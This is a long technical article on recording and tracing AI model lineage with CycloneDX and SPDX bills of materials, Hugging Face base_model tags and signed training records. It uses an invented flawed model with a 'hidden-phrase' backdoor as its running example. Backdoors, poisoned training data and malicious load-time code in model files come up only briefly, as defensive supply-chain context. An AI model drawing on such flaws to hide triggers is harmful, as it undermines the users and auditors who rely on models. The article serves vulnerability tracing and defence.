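The last part of the fragment lists the fine-tune and Wickload as dependencies of Tarnside Desk. It correctly omits Quillow-8B, because Tarnside Desk runs without that model's files. Everything the fine-tune kept from its parent is already in the fine-tune's own weights.

An adapter can't run without its parent's weights, so its parent is both an ancestor and a dependency. A tool that follows only dependencies would find the parents of adapters but miss the parents of full fine-tunes, quantized models and merges.

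None of the common scanners appears to document that it checks the components under `pedigree` for vulnerabilities. A security team can find out what its own scanner does with a short test:

1. Write an inventory with one harmless component, and list `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` as that component's ancestor.
2. Scan it. If the scanner reports CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw, it reads the pedigree.
3. If it doesn't, move the same purl into the main list of components and scan again. The flaw should now appear, which confirms that the scanner could have recognised it.

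It makes sense for a scanner to ignore ancestors in ordinary software. A component usually has an ancestor because someone copied a project and changed it, often to fix a flaw, so an alert for every flaw in the original would produce many false alarms. For models, reading the pedigree would help little at present, because the scanner would also need vulnerability records that use Hugging Face purls, and there are hardly any.

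Tarnside could avoid this problem by listing Quillow-8B as an ordinary component. Scanners would then look it up, but the inventory would incorrectly show a second 16 GB model in Tarnside Desk. A customer might also receive an alert recommending an update to Quillow-8B, but doing so would not change the fine-tune.

### The same family in SPDX 3.0

An SPDX 3.0 file is a graph of elements, each with its own identifier. A link between two elements is also an element, called a relationship. SPDX's *Model and serializations* bases this graph on RDF, a general standard for describing things and the links between them, so a user can load the file into an ordinary graph database.

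SPDX 3.0 has a compulsory core and optional parts called profiles. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile for data. In JSON, the prefixes `ai_`, `dataset_` and `software_` show which profile a name comes from. The following invented fragment describes the same models as before, but omits the creation details, licences and some other required fields.

```json
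"@graph": [
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",               // the fine-tune
    "spdxId": "urn:tarnside:support-model",
    "name": "Quillow-8B-Support",
    "software_packageVersion": "3",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
    "software_packageUrl": "pkg:mlflow/quillow-8b-support@3?repository_url=https:%2F%2Fmlflow.tarnside.example",
    "verifiedUsing": [{ "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256",
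                        "hashValue": "e35b08d1..." }]   // shortened
  },
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",               // the base model
    "spdxId": "urn:tarnside:base-model",
    "name": "Quillow-8B",
    "software_packageUrl": "pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B@4b7e19c2d05fa8361e9b7c40d2f8a65b13ce907a"
  },
  {
    "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:tarnside:support-chats",
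    "name": "Tarnside support conversations",
    "dataset_datasetType": ["text"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",               // the fine-tune's parent
    "spdxId": "urn:tarnside:rel-1",
    "from": "urn:tarnside:support-model",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:tarnside:base-model"],
    "completeness": "complete"            // there are no other parents
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",               // the fine-tune's training data
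    "spdxId": "urn:tarnside:rel-2",
    "from": "urn:tarnside:support-model",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:tarnside:support-chats"]
  }
]
```

In SPDX 3.0, `AIPackage` is a kind of software package, so it inherits fields for a version, a purl and a digest. The base model is a full element, like the fine-tune, which creates the opposite risk from CycloneDX. A scanner that looked up every package in the file would treat Quillow-8B as if Tarnside had installed it.

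SPDX 3.0.1 has 59 relationship types. *RelationshipType* explains that each should read as a sentence from one element to the other, as in "Quillow-8B-Support is a descendant of Quillow-8B". The same fact can also be written in reverse, with `ancestorOf` from Quillow-8B to the fine-tune. Both directions are valid, so a program has to check for both.

The definitions leave some room for interpretation. The current definition of `descendantOf` only repeats that one element is a descendant of the other. An older definition of its counterpart, in SPDX's *Individual*, is a little clearer: an ancestor has the "same lineage but pre-dates" the other element, as with an original file and its modified copy. Neither definition mentions models, so someone who quantizes a model might reasonably choose `hasVariant` instead, or describe quantization as a software build, with the parent as its input and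 the new file as its output.

Links from applications to models present a similar problem. The specification defines `hasDataFile` for a program that uses a data file, and its examples include AI model files, but it states that this relationship "does not imply dependency". So Tarnside could correctly use `hasDataFile` to link Tarnside Desk to its model, and a tool that followed only `dependsOn` would still miss the model.

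An inventory can also conform to the AI profile without listing a parent. SPDX's *AI* requires exactly two relationships for each model, one for the licence its maker declared and one for the licence that the inventory's author concluded applies. The minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group gives a model's accuracy score and the electricity it uses for inference, but no parent, purl or digest.

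| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The component is a model | Type `machine-learning-model` | Class `AIPackage` |
| Where it comes from | `purl` | `packageUrl` |
| Digest | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing`, with a `Hash` |
| Parent | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf`, or `ancestorOf` in reverse |
| Training data | `datasets` in the model card | `trainedOn`, to a `DatasetPackage` |
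| Tuning method | Property `tune_method` | Free text in `informationAboutTraining` |
| Precision of the weights | Property `quantization` | An entry in `hyperparameter`, under any name |
| What it needs in order to run | `dependencies` | `dependsOn` |

### Later versions of SPDX

The next version of SPDX, 3.1, is not final. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate for testing in January and warned that some features might still change. The project's *News & Announcements* page listed no final release as of September.

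According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the candidate increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, updates the AI and Dataset profiles, and adds profiles for services, hardware, safety, supply chains and operations. Bennet co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and Dataset profiles. The group's plans for models include records of fine-tuning lineage and later modifications, which would fill the clearest gap in the table above. A second candidate is due to cover AI agents.

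The current international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, still describes version 2.2.1, which has no AI profile. ISO (2026) has a draft that would replace it with version 3.0. If a contract requires only an inventory under the 2021 standard, the customer cannot insist that the supplier include an `AIPackage`.

### How the SPDX AI profile came about

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how volunteers wrote the AI and Dataset profiles. Several of those volunteers also wrote the paper. The working group started in 2021 and held weekly one-hour calls that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had met 82 times with 92 different participants, although only 20 came to more than six meetings.

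The group considered 103 candidate fields, drawn partly from existing documentation such as model cards. To be included, a field had to be relevant and possible to represent, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. The paper gives a final total of 36 fields, but its separate counts of 20 for AI and 18 for datasets add up to 38. Five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024 after a year of public review, during which the group accepted 16 of 20 proposed changes to the AI parts.

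The group kept the profiles small because early drafts tried to include everything, and companies that didn't keep such detailed records resisted them. By the paper's estimate, an exhaustive inventory for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. The group also used a single field for known biases instead of listing every possible kind.

Discussions at a 2022 conference in Japan suggested that tracking the lineage of models and of data separately would make the standard harder to adopt, so the group merged the two into one field, `dataCollectionProcess`, which ended up in the Dataset profile. This helps explain why the AI profile has a property for the energy used to fine-tune a model but none for the parent model. Users have to record the parent with a general relationship that SPDX already had for files.

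Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the result in four ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Laws and standards | The fields could represent 13 of 14 items of information that the EU AI Act requires, and over 40 clauses of the IEEE 7000 standards on ethical design |
| Uses of AI inventories | The fields covered all 46 requirements that the researchers extracted from eight studies |
| Interviews with ten practitioners | The fields covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment |
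| A large software company, June to September 2024 | The fields could fill all of the company's internal checklists and 60% of its model cards |

These results mostly show that the format has a place for the information. The researchers did much of the matching themselves, although outside groups reviewed part of it. None of the checks measured whether a user could trace a fine-tune back to its parent. The company study is the most informative about practice. When its team tried to describe other organisations' models automatically, using web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's, they could fill only 40% of the fields.

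### Which components descend from Quillow-8B?

Suppose the CNA has published the invented record for Quillow-8B at commit `4b7e19c2`, which is the start of the hash in both fragments. A customer with the inventory for Tarnside Desk wants to know which of their components descend from this model at this commit.

With the CycloneDX file, a program could answer like this:

1. List every component, including any inside other components. This gives Tarnside Desk, the fine-tune, the dataset and Wickload. The step fails if Tarnside left out the model, or supplied an older inventory that doesn't match the installed version.
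2. Read the ancestors of each component, then the ancestors of those ancestors, until there are none left. Only the fine-tune has one. The step fails if Tarnside listed Quillow-8B as a dependency or mentioned it only in a text description.
3. Split the ancestor's purl at the `@` and compare the first part with `pkg:huggingface/quillow-labs/Quillow-8B`. It matches. The step fails if there is no purl, as in CycloneDX's own example, or if Tarnside downloaded the model from a mirror.
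4. Compare the commit. It matches, so the fine-tune is a descendant. The step fails if Tarnside wrote `main` or left out the commit.
5. Follow the dependencies backwards to find what uses the fine-tune. The answer is Tarnside Desk.

In the SPDX file, the search starts from the other end:

1. Find every element whose `packageUrl` is Quillow-8B at that commit. This gives `urn:tarnside:base-model`. The step fails if the purl is somewhere else, since SPDX also allows it in a list of external identifiers.
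2. Find each `descendantOf` relationship that points to this element, and each `ancestorOf` relationship that starts from it. The element at the other end is a child. Here it is the fine-tune. The step fails if Tarnside used `hasVariant` or a build record, or reversed the direction by mistake.
3. Repeat the second step for each new child until no more appear. The program should remember which elements it has visited. Otherwise, a mistaken record in which two models each descend from the other would keep it running forever.
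4. Find the products that use these models, through `dependsOn`, `contains` or `hasDataFile`. In a full inventory, this gives Tarnside Desk.

In a graph database, the third step is usually simpler if the parent relationships are first converted into direct links. SPARQL, the usual query language for RDF, can follow a direct link to any depth with one symbol. But an SPDX relationship is an element between two others, so the query has to check its type each time.

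The clinic is a harder case because its model is two steps removed from Quillow-8B. Suppose pell's inventory names only the immediate parent, using the purl `pkg:huggingface/tarnside/Quillow-8B-Support`, copied from the page where Tarnside published the weights. The clinic also obtains Tarnside's inventory, which links that fine-tune to Quillow-8B. But Tarnside's inventory identifies the fine-tune by its address on Tarnside's private server, so the two purls don't match and the search stops before reaching Quillow-8B.

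Several things could repair the chain. If both inventories include the digest of the fine-tune's weights, the program can join them on that. In SPDX, Tarnside could add the Hugging Face purl as a second identifier, but a CycloneDX component has only one `purl` field. Or pell could copy the whole chain into the new inventory, which works in either format but repeats any mistake Tarnside made.

Long chains of parent records break easily, even when most makers record the parent correctly. If nine makers in ten did so, and their mistakes were independent, a search would reach a grandparent 81% of the time and an ancestor five generations back only 59% of the time.

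A new commit may contain the same weights, so a program shouldn't rule out a match just because the commits differ. It would be safer to report "same repository, different commit" as a possible match, and compare the digests if both are available. A component with no recorded parent should also count as unknown, because in most inventories a base model can't be distinguished from a derivative whose maker didn't mention the parent.

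### How a child's inventory should name its parent

Sigstore's model-transparency project develops tools for signing models. Its issue 588 proposes that a child model's signature cover only the child's files and be completely independent of the parent's signature. The build provenance, a record of how someone produced the files, would also stand alone. The child's bill of materials would identify the parent, through SPDX's ancestor and descendant relationships or CycloneDX's pedigree.

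Under the proposal, a fine-tune's inventory would include the base model, the tuning data and any new software. The Tarnside fragments contain close to the same information. A quantized model's inventory could be nearly identical to its parent's, with a note about the quantization.

If pell copied Tarnside's inventory and changed only the name and precision, the file would still list Quillow-8B as the ancestor but would omit Tarnside's fine-tune, Quillow-8B-Support. A search for descendants of Quillow-8B would find the clinic's file, but a search for descendants of Quillow-8B-Support would miss it. Pell would have to add Quillow-8B-Support as the new immediate parent.

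Developers disagree about whether the provenance record should list a model's parent. A proposal for SLSA, a framework for documenting how software is built, would list the parent there as a build input, like a library. The preference in issue 588 is to list it in the bill of materials, partly because SLSA doesn't yet require anyone to verify the provenance of a build's inputs.

With independent signatures, the link between parent and child rests on the word of the child's maker, and pell could sign a false statement. *TAIBOM*, which proposes a rival scheme with signed links from one stage to the next, makes the related criticism that neither CycloneDX nor SPDX establishes cryptographic links between a model's components and their descriptions. Signed links would show who made a claim and whether anyone has changed it since, but pell's claim could still be wrong. Red Hat Research's project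 includes work on checking a fine-tune's claimed parent, which would address this problem directly.

### Hosted models with undisclosed parents

A company that uses a hosted model can't supply a digest, and the provider often hasn't disclosed the model's parents or training data. The inventory should still list the model, because a record about the service may have nothing else to match.

CycloneDX offers two ways to do this. The company can list a `machine-learning-model` component with the provider's name for the model, leaving out the digest and the ancestors. Or it can list a service, which has fields for the provider and the endpoint. A service entry has no place for a pedigree or a model card, so a thorough inventory might list both the component and the service and link them through `dependencies`.

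In SPDX 3.0, the hosted model is an `AIPackage`, like any other model. The service profile in version 3.1 may suit it better, but the contents Bennet lists for that profile, such as subscription terms, deployment configuration and usage data, don't include a model's parents.

SPDX is better at expressing ignorance. A relationship can point to one of two special elements, `NoneElement` or `NoAssertionElement`, which makes it possible to separate cases that look the same in many CycloneDX files:

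| Situation | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no parent | A free-text note in `pedigree` | `descendantOf`, pointing to `NoneElement` |
| The provider won't name the parent | A free-text note in `pedigree` | `descendantOf`, pointing to `NoAssertionElement` |
| One parent is known, but there may be others | The known parent and a free-text note | `descendantOf`, with `completeness` set to `incomplete` |
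| Nobody recorded anything | No `pedigree` | No relationship |

With the SPDX version, the program from the previous example can return "no" in the first case and "unknown" in the second. But `NoAssertionElement` can mean either that a provider kept the parent secret or that the inventory's author didn't look. SPDX developers have discussed separate markers for facts known to be missing and facts that someone has withheld.

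For a hosted model, the inventory's date matters as much as its contents. If a customer of the fictional `tarnside-support` saved a dated inventory every month, the inventories would at least show when the customer was using the service.

### Comparing and converting the two formats

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that companies tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for vulnerability management and automated security checks. The formats' fields for describing models partly reflect this. SPDX has more relationship types and can record whether a list of parents is complete. CycloneDX has more specific terms for tuning methods, and its nested pedigree is easier to read and write by hand.

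Each side's criticism of the other deserves some caution. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who worked on SPDX, write that CycloneDX "overlooks lifecycle complexities", but its pedigree can represent a chain of derivatives of any length. *TAIBOM* faults SPDX for having no specific structure for datasets, but version 3.0 has a Dataset profile. The ISO draft lists 13 properties in that profile, including the data's size, known biases and anonymization method.

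Tools for producing the AI parts are still at an early stage. Bennet describes an SPDX tool that collects facts about a model from sources such as Hugging Face, GitHub and user guides, flags contradictions between them, and generates an inventory. In February 2026 it was a demonstration version available on request. Large projects can produce SPDX inventories routinely. The Python Software Foundation has included them with its official releases since Python 3.14, though they describe software, not models.

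Many organisations will receive both formats and convert one to the other. Names, purls and digests should survive, and an ancestor in CycloneDX corresponds well to `descendantOf`. Other details are easier to lose:

- SPDX distinguishes the data a model was trained on from the data used to test it (`trainedOn` and `testedOn`). CycloneDX's model card has a single list of datasets for both training and operation.
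- CycloneDX's example reports a word error rate of 3.2% for general English, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. SPDX's `metric` has room for a name and a value, so the language and the interval have to go into the text or disappear.
- The tuning method has no SPDX field of its own. The draft standard does have an extension for carrying CycloneDX properties over unchanged, but the program that reads the file has to support it.
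- The SPDX statement that a list of parents is complete has no obvious equivalent in CycloneDX's pedigree.

A converter can also lose the parent altogether if it copies only the main list of CycloneDX components and skips `pedigree`. The resulting SPDX file would be valid but would not show that Quillow-8B-Support has a parent. Users can check for this by running the same lineage search before and after conversion.

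## What published bills of materials for models leave out

CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for most of what a customer needs to trace a flaw, including the model's parent and its digest. To test whether inventories use these fields in practice, researchers have generated inventories from the public pages of open models and counted what they contained.

### 97,940 inventories from Hugging Face

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman report the largest test so far in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads (about 3%), and ran the OWASP AIBOM Generator on each. Given a Hugging Face model's name, this open-source tool reads the model's page and settings and writes a CycloneDX inventory. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the tool's developers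 released it before the standards had settled and later gave it to OWASP.

The generator also scores each inventory's completeness out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields present in each of five categories by that category's maximum points, then adds up the results. It deducts 10% from the total if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are, and a further 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing.

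| Category | What it covers | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | The structure of the CycloneDX file | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | The supplier, the model's purpose and similar facts | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Component basics | Name, type, version, purl, description, licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | Datasets, settings, limitations, test results | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
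| External references | Links to the download page, source code and papers | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57. The mean final score was 54.31, a little under 5% lower, so the 5% penalty probably applied to nearly every model.

A model with an almost empty page could still score nearly half the points on this scale. Suppose pell uploads the invented 4-bit file with such a page, and it gets the lowest share that any model in the study got in each category: 100%, 40%, 71.5%, 6% and 50%. That gives 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, which equals the lowest score in the study. The highest was 68.7, only 22 points more.

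The 269 models that reached 68.7 included many quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Customers most need to know a model's parent when the model is this kind of copy.

### Why names, versions and purls reach 100%

The required fields are the format's name and version, and the inventory's serial number and version number. The generator can write all of them for any model, so they contain no information about the model itself.

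The model's name, type, version and purl were also present in every inventory. To start the generator, the user has to enter a name such as `quillow-labs/Quillow-8B`, which is enough to produce the name and a basic purl. The type is always a machine-learning model. The 100% rate therefore reflects how the tool works and is almost no evidence of how carefully people document their models.

The version is the most important of these fields for matching, and the least certain. Erfan and colleagues measured whether the field was present, not what it contained, so a commit hash, `main` and a default of `1.0` would have counted equally. For the description field, the difference between presence and content was large. The field was present in 99.99% of the inventories, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description rather than placeholder text.

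A customer can check the version in a few minutes by generating an inventory for a model and comparing the listed version with the commit hash on the model's page. If they differ, the customer should add the commit hash to the inventory by hand.

### Documentation and matching need different fields

The fields that Erfan and colleagues report include neither a digest nor a parent model. They collected information on base models from Hugging Face, but they used the generator's own scoring method and did not add a field for that information. Tarnside could therefore get a high score for Quillow-8B-Support without mentioning Quillow-8B.

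| What someone matching a flaw needs to know | Field | Result in the 97,940 inventories |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | Name and purl | Present in all |
| Which release is it? | Version, ideally a commit hash | Present in all, contents not measured |
| Are these the same files? | Digest | Not scored |
| Which model did it come from? | Parent | Not scored |
| How did someone change it? | Tuning method or precision | Not scored separately |

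Most of the missing points were for other things. The inventories named datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. These details help people choose a model or check that it is legal to use, but they do little to help a clinic find out whether its file has the hidden-phrase flaw. If Tarnside wrote two more pages about its model's limitations, the score would probably go up, but a search for descendants of Quillow-8B would still find nothing.

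*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) lists fields that come closer to what is needed to match a model to a vulnerability record, including the version or commit, the base model, the quantization scheme and a hash of the configuration file. A program uses this file to assemble the model from its weights, so editing it can change the model's behaviour without changing the digest of the weights.

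The same work finds a way to record the base model in SPDX 3.0 but no clear one in CycloneDX 1.6. This seems too harsh, because a CycloneDX inventory can list the base model under `pedigree`. But if specialists can miss that field when looking for it, the people who write inventory tools probably can too.

### ALOHA and the differences between generators

In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier generator that also turns Hugging Face pages into CycloneDX inventories. They randomly sampled 312 of the 1,643 models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. On average, the inventories contained 61% of the expected fields.

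| Field | ALOHA, 312 models | OWASP generator, 97,940 models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 91% | 73% |
| Description | 43% | 99.99%, but only 0.2% meaningful |
| Datasets | 28% | 39% |
| Intended use | 25% | 0% |
| Test results | 13% | 0% |

The samples are too different for a close comparison, since ALOHA's models were more popular and the team examined them in February 2025, over a year before the larger study. But the choice of models can't easily explain the zeros, because if a quarter of the pages in one sample described the model's intended use, it isn't plausible that none of the 97,940 in the other did. The OWASP generator most likely failed to extract that information or put it somewhere else. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may have influenced which fields appeared. Their advice to model makers to write fuller pages is sensible, but some of the gaps they measured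 come from the tool.

D'Avino and colleagues also examined why fields were missing. In 78% of cases the information was not on the page. In 22% it was there, but under a heading that ALOHA didn't recognise, and in under 1% the model's author had restricted access to the page. Hugging Face offers a template with standard headings, but many model authors ignore it. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 699 had the template's heading "Uses", while 1,189 had "Usage". A better program could recover about a fifth of the missing fields, but model authors would have to supply the rest.

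If a model's page declares a parent, ALOHA records the parent's name in CycloneDX's general list of properties rather than under `pedigree`. A program that followed pedigrees from child to parent, as in the search for Quillow-8B's descendants, would miss it. ALOHA's published example, an inventory of the model bitnet_b1_58-3B, has no version, purl or digest for the model. The line `"version": 1` in the example refers to the version of the inventory.

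Two valid CycloneDX inventories of the same model could share no identifier except the model's name. Nobody seems to have published a test of several generators on the same AI models, which would show how often this happens. For ordinary software, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared six tools on 3,287 code repositories and found that their results agreed on less than 13% of packages on average. Some tools' results also contradicted those of their own earlier versions. Generating an inventory is easier for a model, because it describes one main component that the user specifies, but generators could still record different values for the version and the parent.

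ALOHA and the OWASP generator both start from a Hugging Face page, so neither can describe a model that exists only as a hosted service. Some commercial catalogues list hosted models. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* gives the example identifier `pkg:generic/google/gemini-2.0-flash`, which has no version component and so is no more specific than the model's name.

### Recording the inventory during training

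All these tools rely on descriptions written after a model was trained. *TAIBOM* points out that model cards are self-reported and that nothing checks them against the training data, the code or the derived models. An alternative is to create the inventory during training.

*AIGen* (2026) uses MLflow's training logs to produce SPDX 3.0 inventories. In a trial on eight open-source projects, it filled in 124 fields, and evaluators rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good. A language model writes some of the text, and it occasionally invented details. This may do little harm in a description, but if the inventory listed an invented parent model, alerts would go to the wrong people.

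Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, go further and take the job away from the model's maker. In their prototype, the maker uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run any other code. The platform then does the following:

1. It trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings and the software environment.
2. It computes SHA-256 digests of the files that went in and the files that came out.
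3. It puts the digests into a signed statement, using in-toto, a framework for proving how someone produced a piece of software.
4. It writes a CycloneDX inventory that refers to this statement, and signs that too.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check whether the files have changed since training. An auditor can also use the dataset's digest to confirm which data the maker used, if the maker is willing to show them the data.

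The signed statement helps trace a flaw because it contains the digests of both the starting model and the result. Suppose the fictional Tarnside had fine-tuned Quillow-8B on a platform like this. A customer could check the parent model by comparing the starting model's digest with the one Quillow Labs published, instead of relying on Tarnside's claim. The digests would not match if Tarnside had converted the weights to another format before fine-tuning.

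The statement covers only what happened on the platform. When pell downloads Tarnside's model and quantizes it on a home computer, the result has no signed record. Vandendriessche and colleagues also leave it to future work to link several inventories automatically into a full lineage. A signed model can still be unsafe, because the platform checks that a dataset is well formed but would accept poisoned data in the right format and record its digest. An attacker who broke out of the container or stole the signing key could forge the records.

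Creating an inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small models on a single machine. Computing the digest of a 16 GB file would take longer, but still very little time compared with training a model of that size. The restrictions on makers are a bigger drawback than the added time. The prototype supports only certain tasks on images and tables, works only in TensorFlow, and doesn't let makers use their own training scripts. A company like Tarnside would have to give up its usual tools, and so far few customers have a reason to demand that it do so.

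### What CISA and the G7 ask for

Governments could ask for particular fields. On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations replaced a 2021 US list of the basic information any software inventory should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds ten elements, including each component's digest and the method used to compute it. The new list applies to AI software and hosted services as well as ordinary programs.

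An inventory that meets CISA's list should include a digest for a downloadable model, but the OWASP generator's score does not count digests. None of the ten new elements records a model's parent. CISA treats AI-specific elements as out of scope and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

CISA has revised its expectations for the component's version, which was already on the list. A customer using a hosted model may have only an alias to enter there. CISA has also revised its expectations for stating unknowns explicitly, and suppliers could apply these to undisclosed parent models.

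*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7, 2026), published on 12 May 2026, sorts its elements into clusters, starting with metadata. The Italian and German cybersecurity agencies led the G7 group behind it. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes the result as what "can reasonably be expected" of an AI inventory and expects the document to change as AI develops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 group considers an inventory "not sufficient" by itself and wants it connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

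Neither document requires anyone to supply a parent, a digest or a hosted model's version. CISA states that its elements "do not create new requirements", and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the G7 guidance as voluntary, unlike related duties under the EU AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software inventory in their technical documentation. For now, a customer who wants to know a model's parent would do best to ask in the contract for the parent's name, commit and digest.

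## Tracing which models descend from a flawed one

A customer can learn from a contract which model a supplier started from. The CNA in the worked example needs to trace in the other direction. It knows that the fictional Quillow-8B has a flaw, and it wants a list of every model made from it. It can start with the models whose makers declared a parent. If a maker declared nothing, the evidence has to come from the model itself.

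### The base_model tag

On Hugging Face, a model's description page begins with a block of machine-readable settings. One of them, `base_model`, holds the name of the parent's repository, and another holds the type of relation. For pell's invented 4-bit file, the two lines would be:

```yaml
base_model: tarnside/Quillow-8B-Support
base_model_relation: quantized
```

A model's relation to its base model can be `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. If the maker leaves it out, Hugging Face tries to infer it. The maker of a merge can list several parents. The site turns the base model and relation into a searchable tag, such as `base_model:quantized:tarnside/Quillow-8B-Support`, so a program can find every model with that tag. Unlike the lineage fields in a bill of materials, this information is on the model's download page, so nobody has to ask for a separate file.

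Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent model. Some of the rest are base models, which have no parent, but over half of all models had no description page, and many of those must be derivatives.

The same researchers used the models that did name a parent to map about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, joined by more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, there could be at most about 63,000 links, so roughly 2,000 or more presumably come from models with several parents.

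### Listing every descendant

Suppose for a moment that every tag included the parent's exact commit. A program could then list the descendants like this:

1. Start a list with one entry, the flawed commit `quillow-labs/Quillow-8B@4b7e19c2`.
2. Take the first entry that the program hasn't processed, and look up every model made directly from it.
3. Add each of those models to the end of the list, unless it is already there.
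4. Repeat the second and third steps until every entry has had its turn. Everything after the first entry is a descendant.

Programmers call this a breadth-first search, because it finds all the children before any grandchildren. In the invented family, the first round adds Tarnside's fine-tune, the second adds pell's 4-bit version and the third adds nothing. A family with 300 derivatives would need 301 lookups, which would take a few minutes.

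The real tag has no place for a commit, though. Suppose the fictional Quillow Labs published clean weights in January, replaced them with flawed ones in March and fixed the flaw in June. A fine-tune with the tag `quillow-labs/Quillow-8B` could come from any of the three. Its upload date can rule out the flawed release but can't confirm it. A fine-tune uploaded in February can't come from the March weights. If it was uploaded in July, the maker may have used the June weights or a copy downloaded in April, so the program can only mark it as a possible descendant. Everything made from that fine-tune is then a possible descendant too.

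Researchers have better data on ordinary software than on models. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, drew two graphs of the packages that people use to build language model applications. One has a node for every version of every package, with 123,992 nodes for PyPI alone. The other includes only the latest version of each package, which reduces the PyPI count to 10,354. The smaller graph is easier to read, but it can't show that a flaw affected only some versions. Hugging Face's tags support only this smaller kind of graph for models, with one node per model.

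A missing tag is worse than a vague one. If Tarnside left its tag out, the search would stop at Quillow-8B and miss both Tarnside's model and pell's, even though pell had filled in the tag correctly. Gaps multiply along a chain, as in bills of materials. If 30% of makers declared the parent, independently of one another, the search would reach only 9% of grandchildren. The true figure is probably higher for widely used models, since their makers tend to document more.

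Tags can also be false, because makers fill them in themselves. Someone might name a famous parent to attract downloads, which would put an unrelated model and all its derivatives on the CNA's list. Someone who broke Quillow-8B's licence might name a different parent, and the list would omit a model that belongs on it.

Horwitz and colleagues think stricter documentation rules would fail, and compare them to the advice that programmers should document their code, which everyone endorses but few follow. New rules also wouldn't cover the models already online. The commit seems easier to record than the other details, because the software that downloads a parent model can find out which commit it received and could write it into the child's settings without anyone having to supply it.

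### 16,977 flagged models and their relatives

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar used these tags to measure how far flawed models spread. They began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI's scanners look for code in a model file that runs when someone loads the file, for backdoors in a model's architecture, and for unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model.

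| Where they looked | Flagged models with a match | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parents | 3,765 (22.2%) | 530 different parents; 57 of the 3,765 models have a parent that is also flagged |
| Declared children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children, 43 of them also flagged, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
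| Hugging Face Spaces, which are public web apps | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Very few flagged models had children, and a handful had most of the 419 children. Four models, with 100, 50, 32 and 24 children, account for about half. Someone warning the makers of derivatives could cover many of the derivatives by starting with those four families.

Only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent (1.5%) had a flagged parent, which is low if flaws mostly pass from parent to child. One likely reason is that many of the flaws are in the model's file, so they can enter at any generation, whenever somebody saves a new file. Of the 289 flagged models in real code that the researchers examined closely, 237 had a flaw of this kind, involving code that runs when the model is loaded. Some parents may also never have been scanned. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about how often models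 inherit a flaw in the weights, like Quillow-8B's hidden phrase.

The study's main example is a small sentiment classifier, `lxyuan/distilbert-student` (the researchers shortened its name), which people had downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because loading its PyTorch file could run an attacker's code. Nguyen, Le and Babar found 594 mentions of it in 449 code repositories, five of which publish container images that include it. Another 82 Spaces use it.

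It also has 24 fine-tuned children, with 11,925 downloads between them, about half the total for all 419 children in the study. Four of the 24 had moved to the Safetensors format, which stores no executable code, and the other 20 kept the older `.bin` format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, and several triggered warnings about the code that their files import. The four that changed format are still descendants, but they can't have inherited a flaw that depends on the old format.

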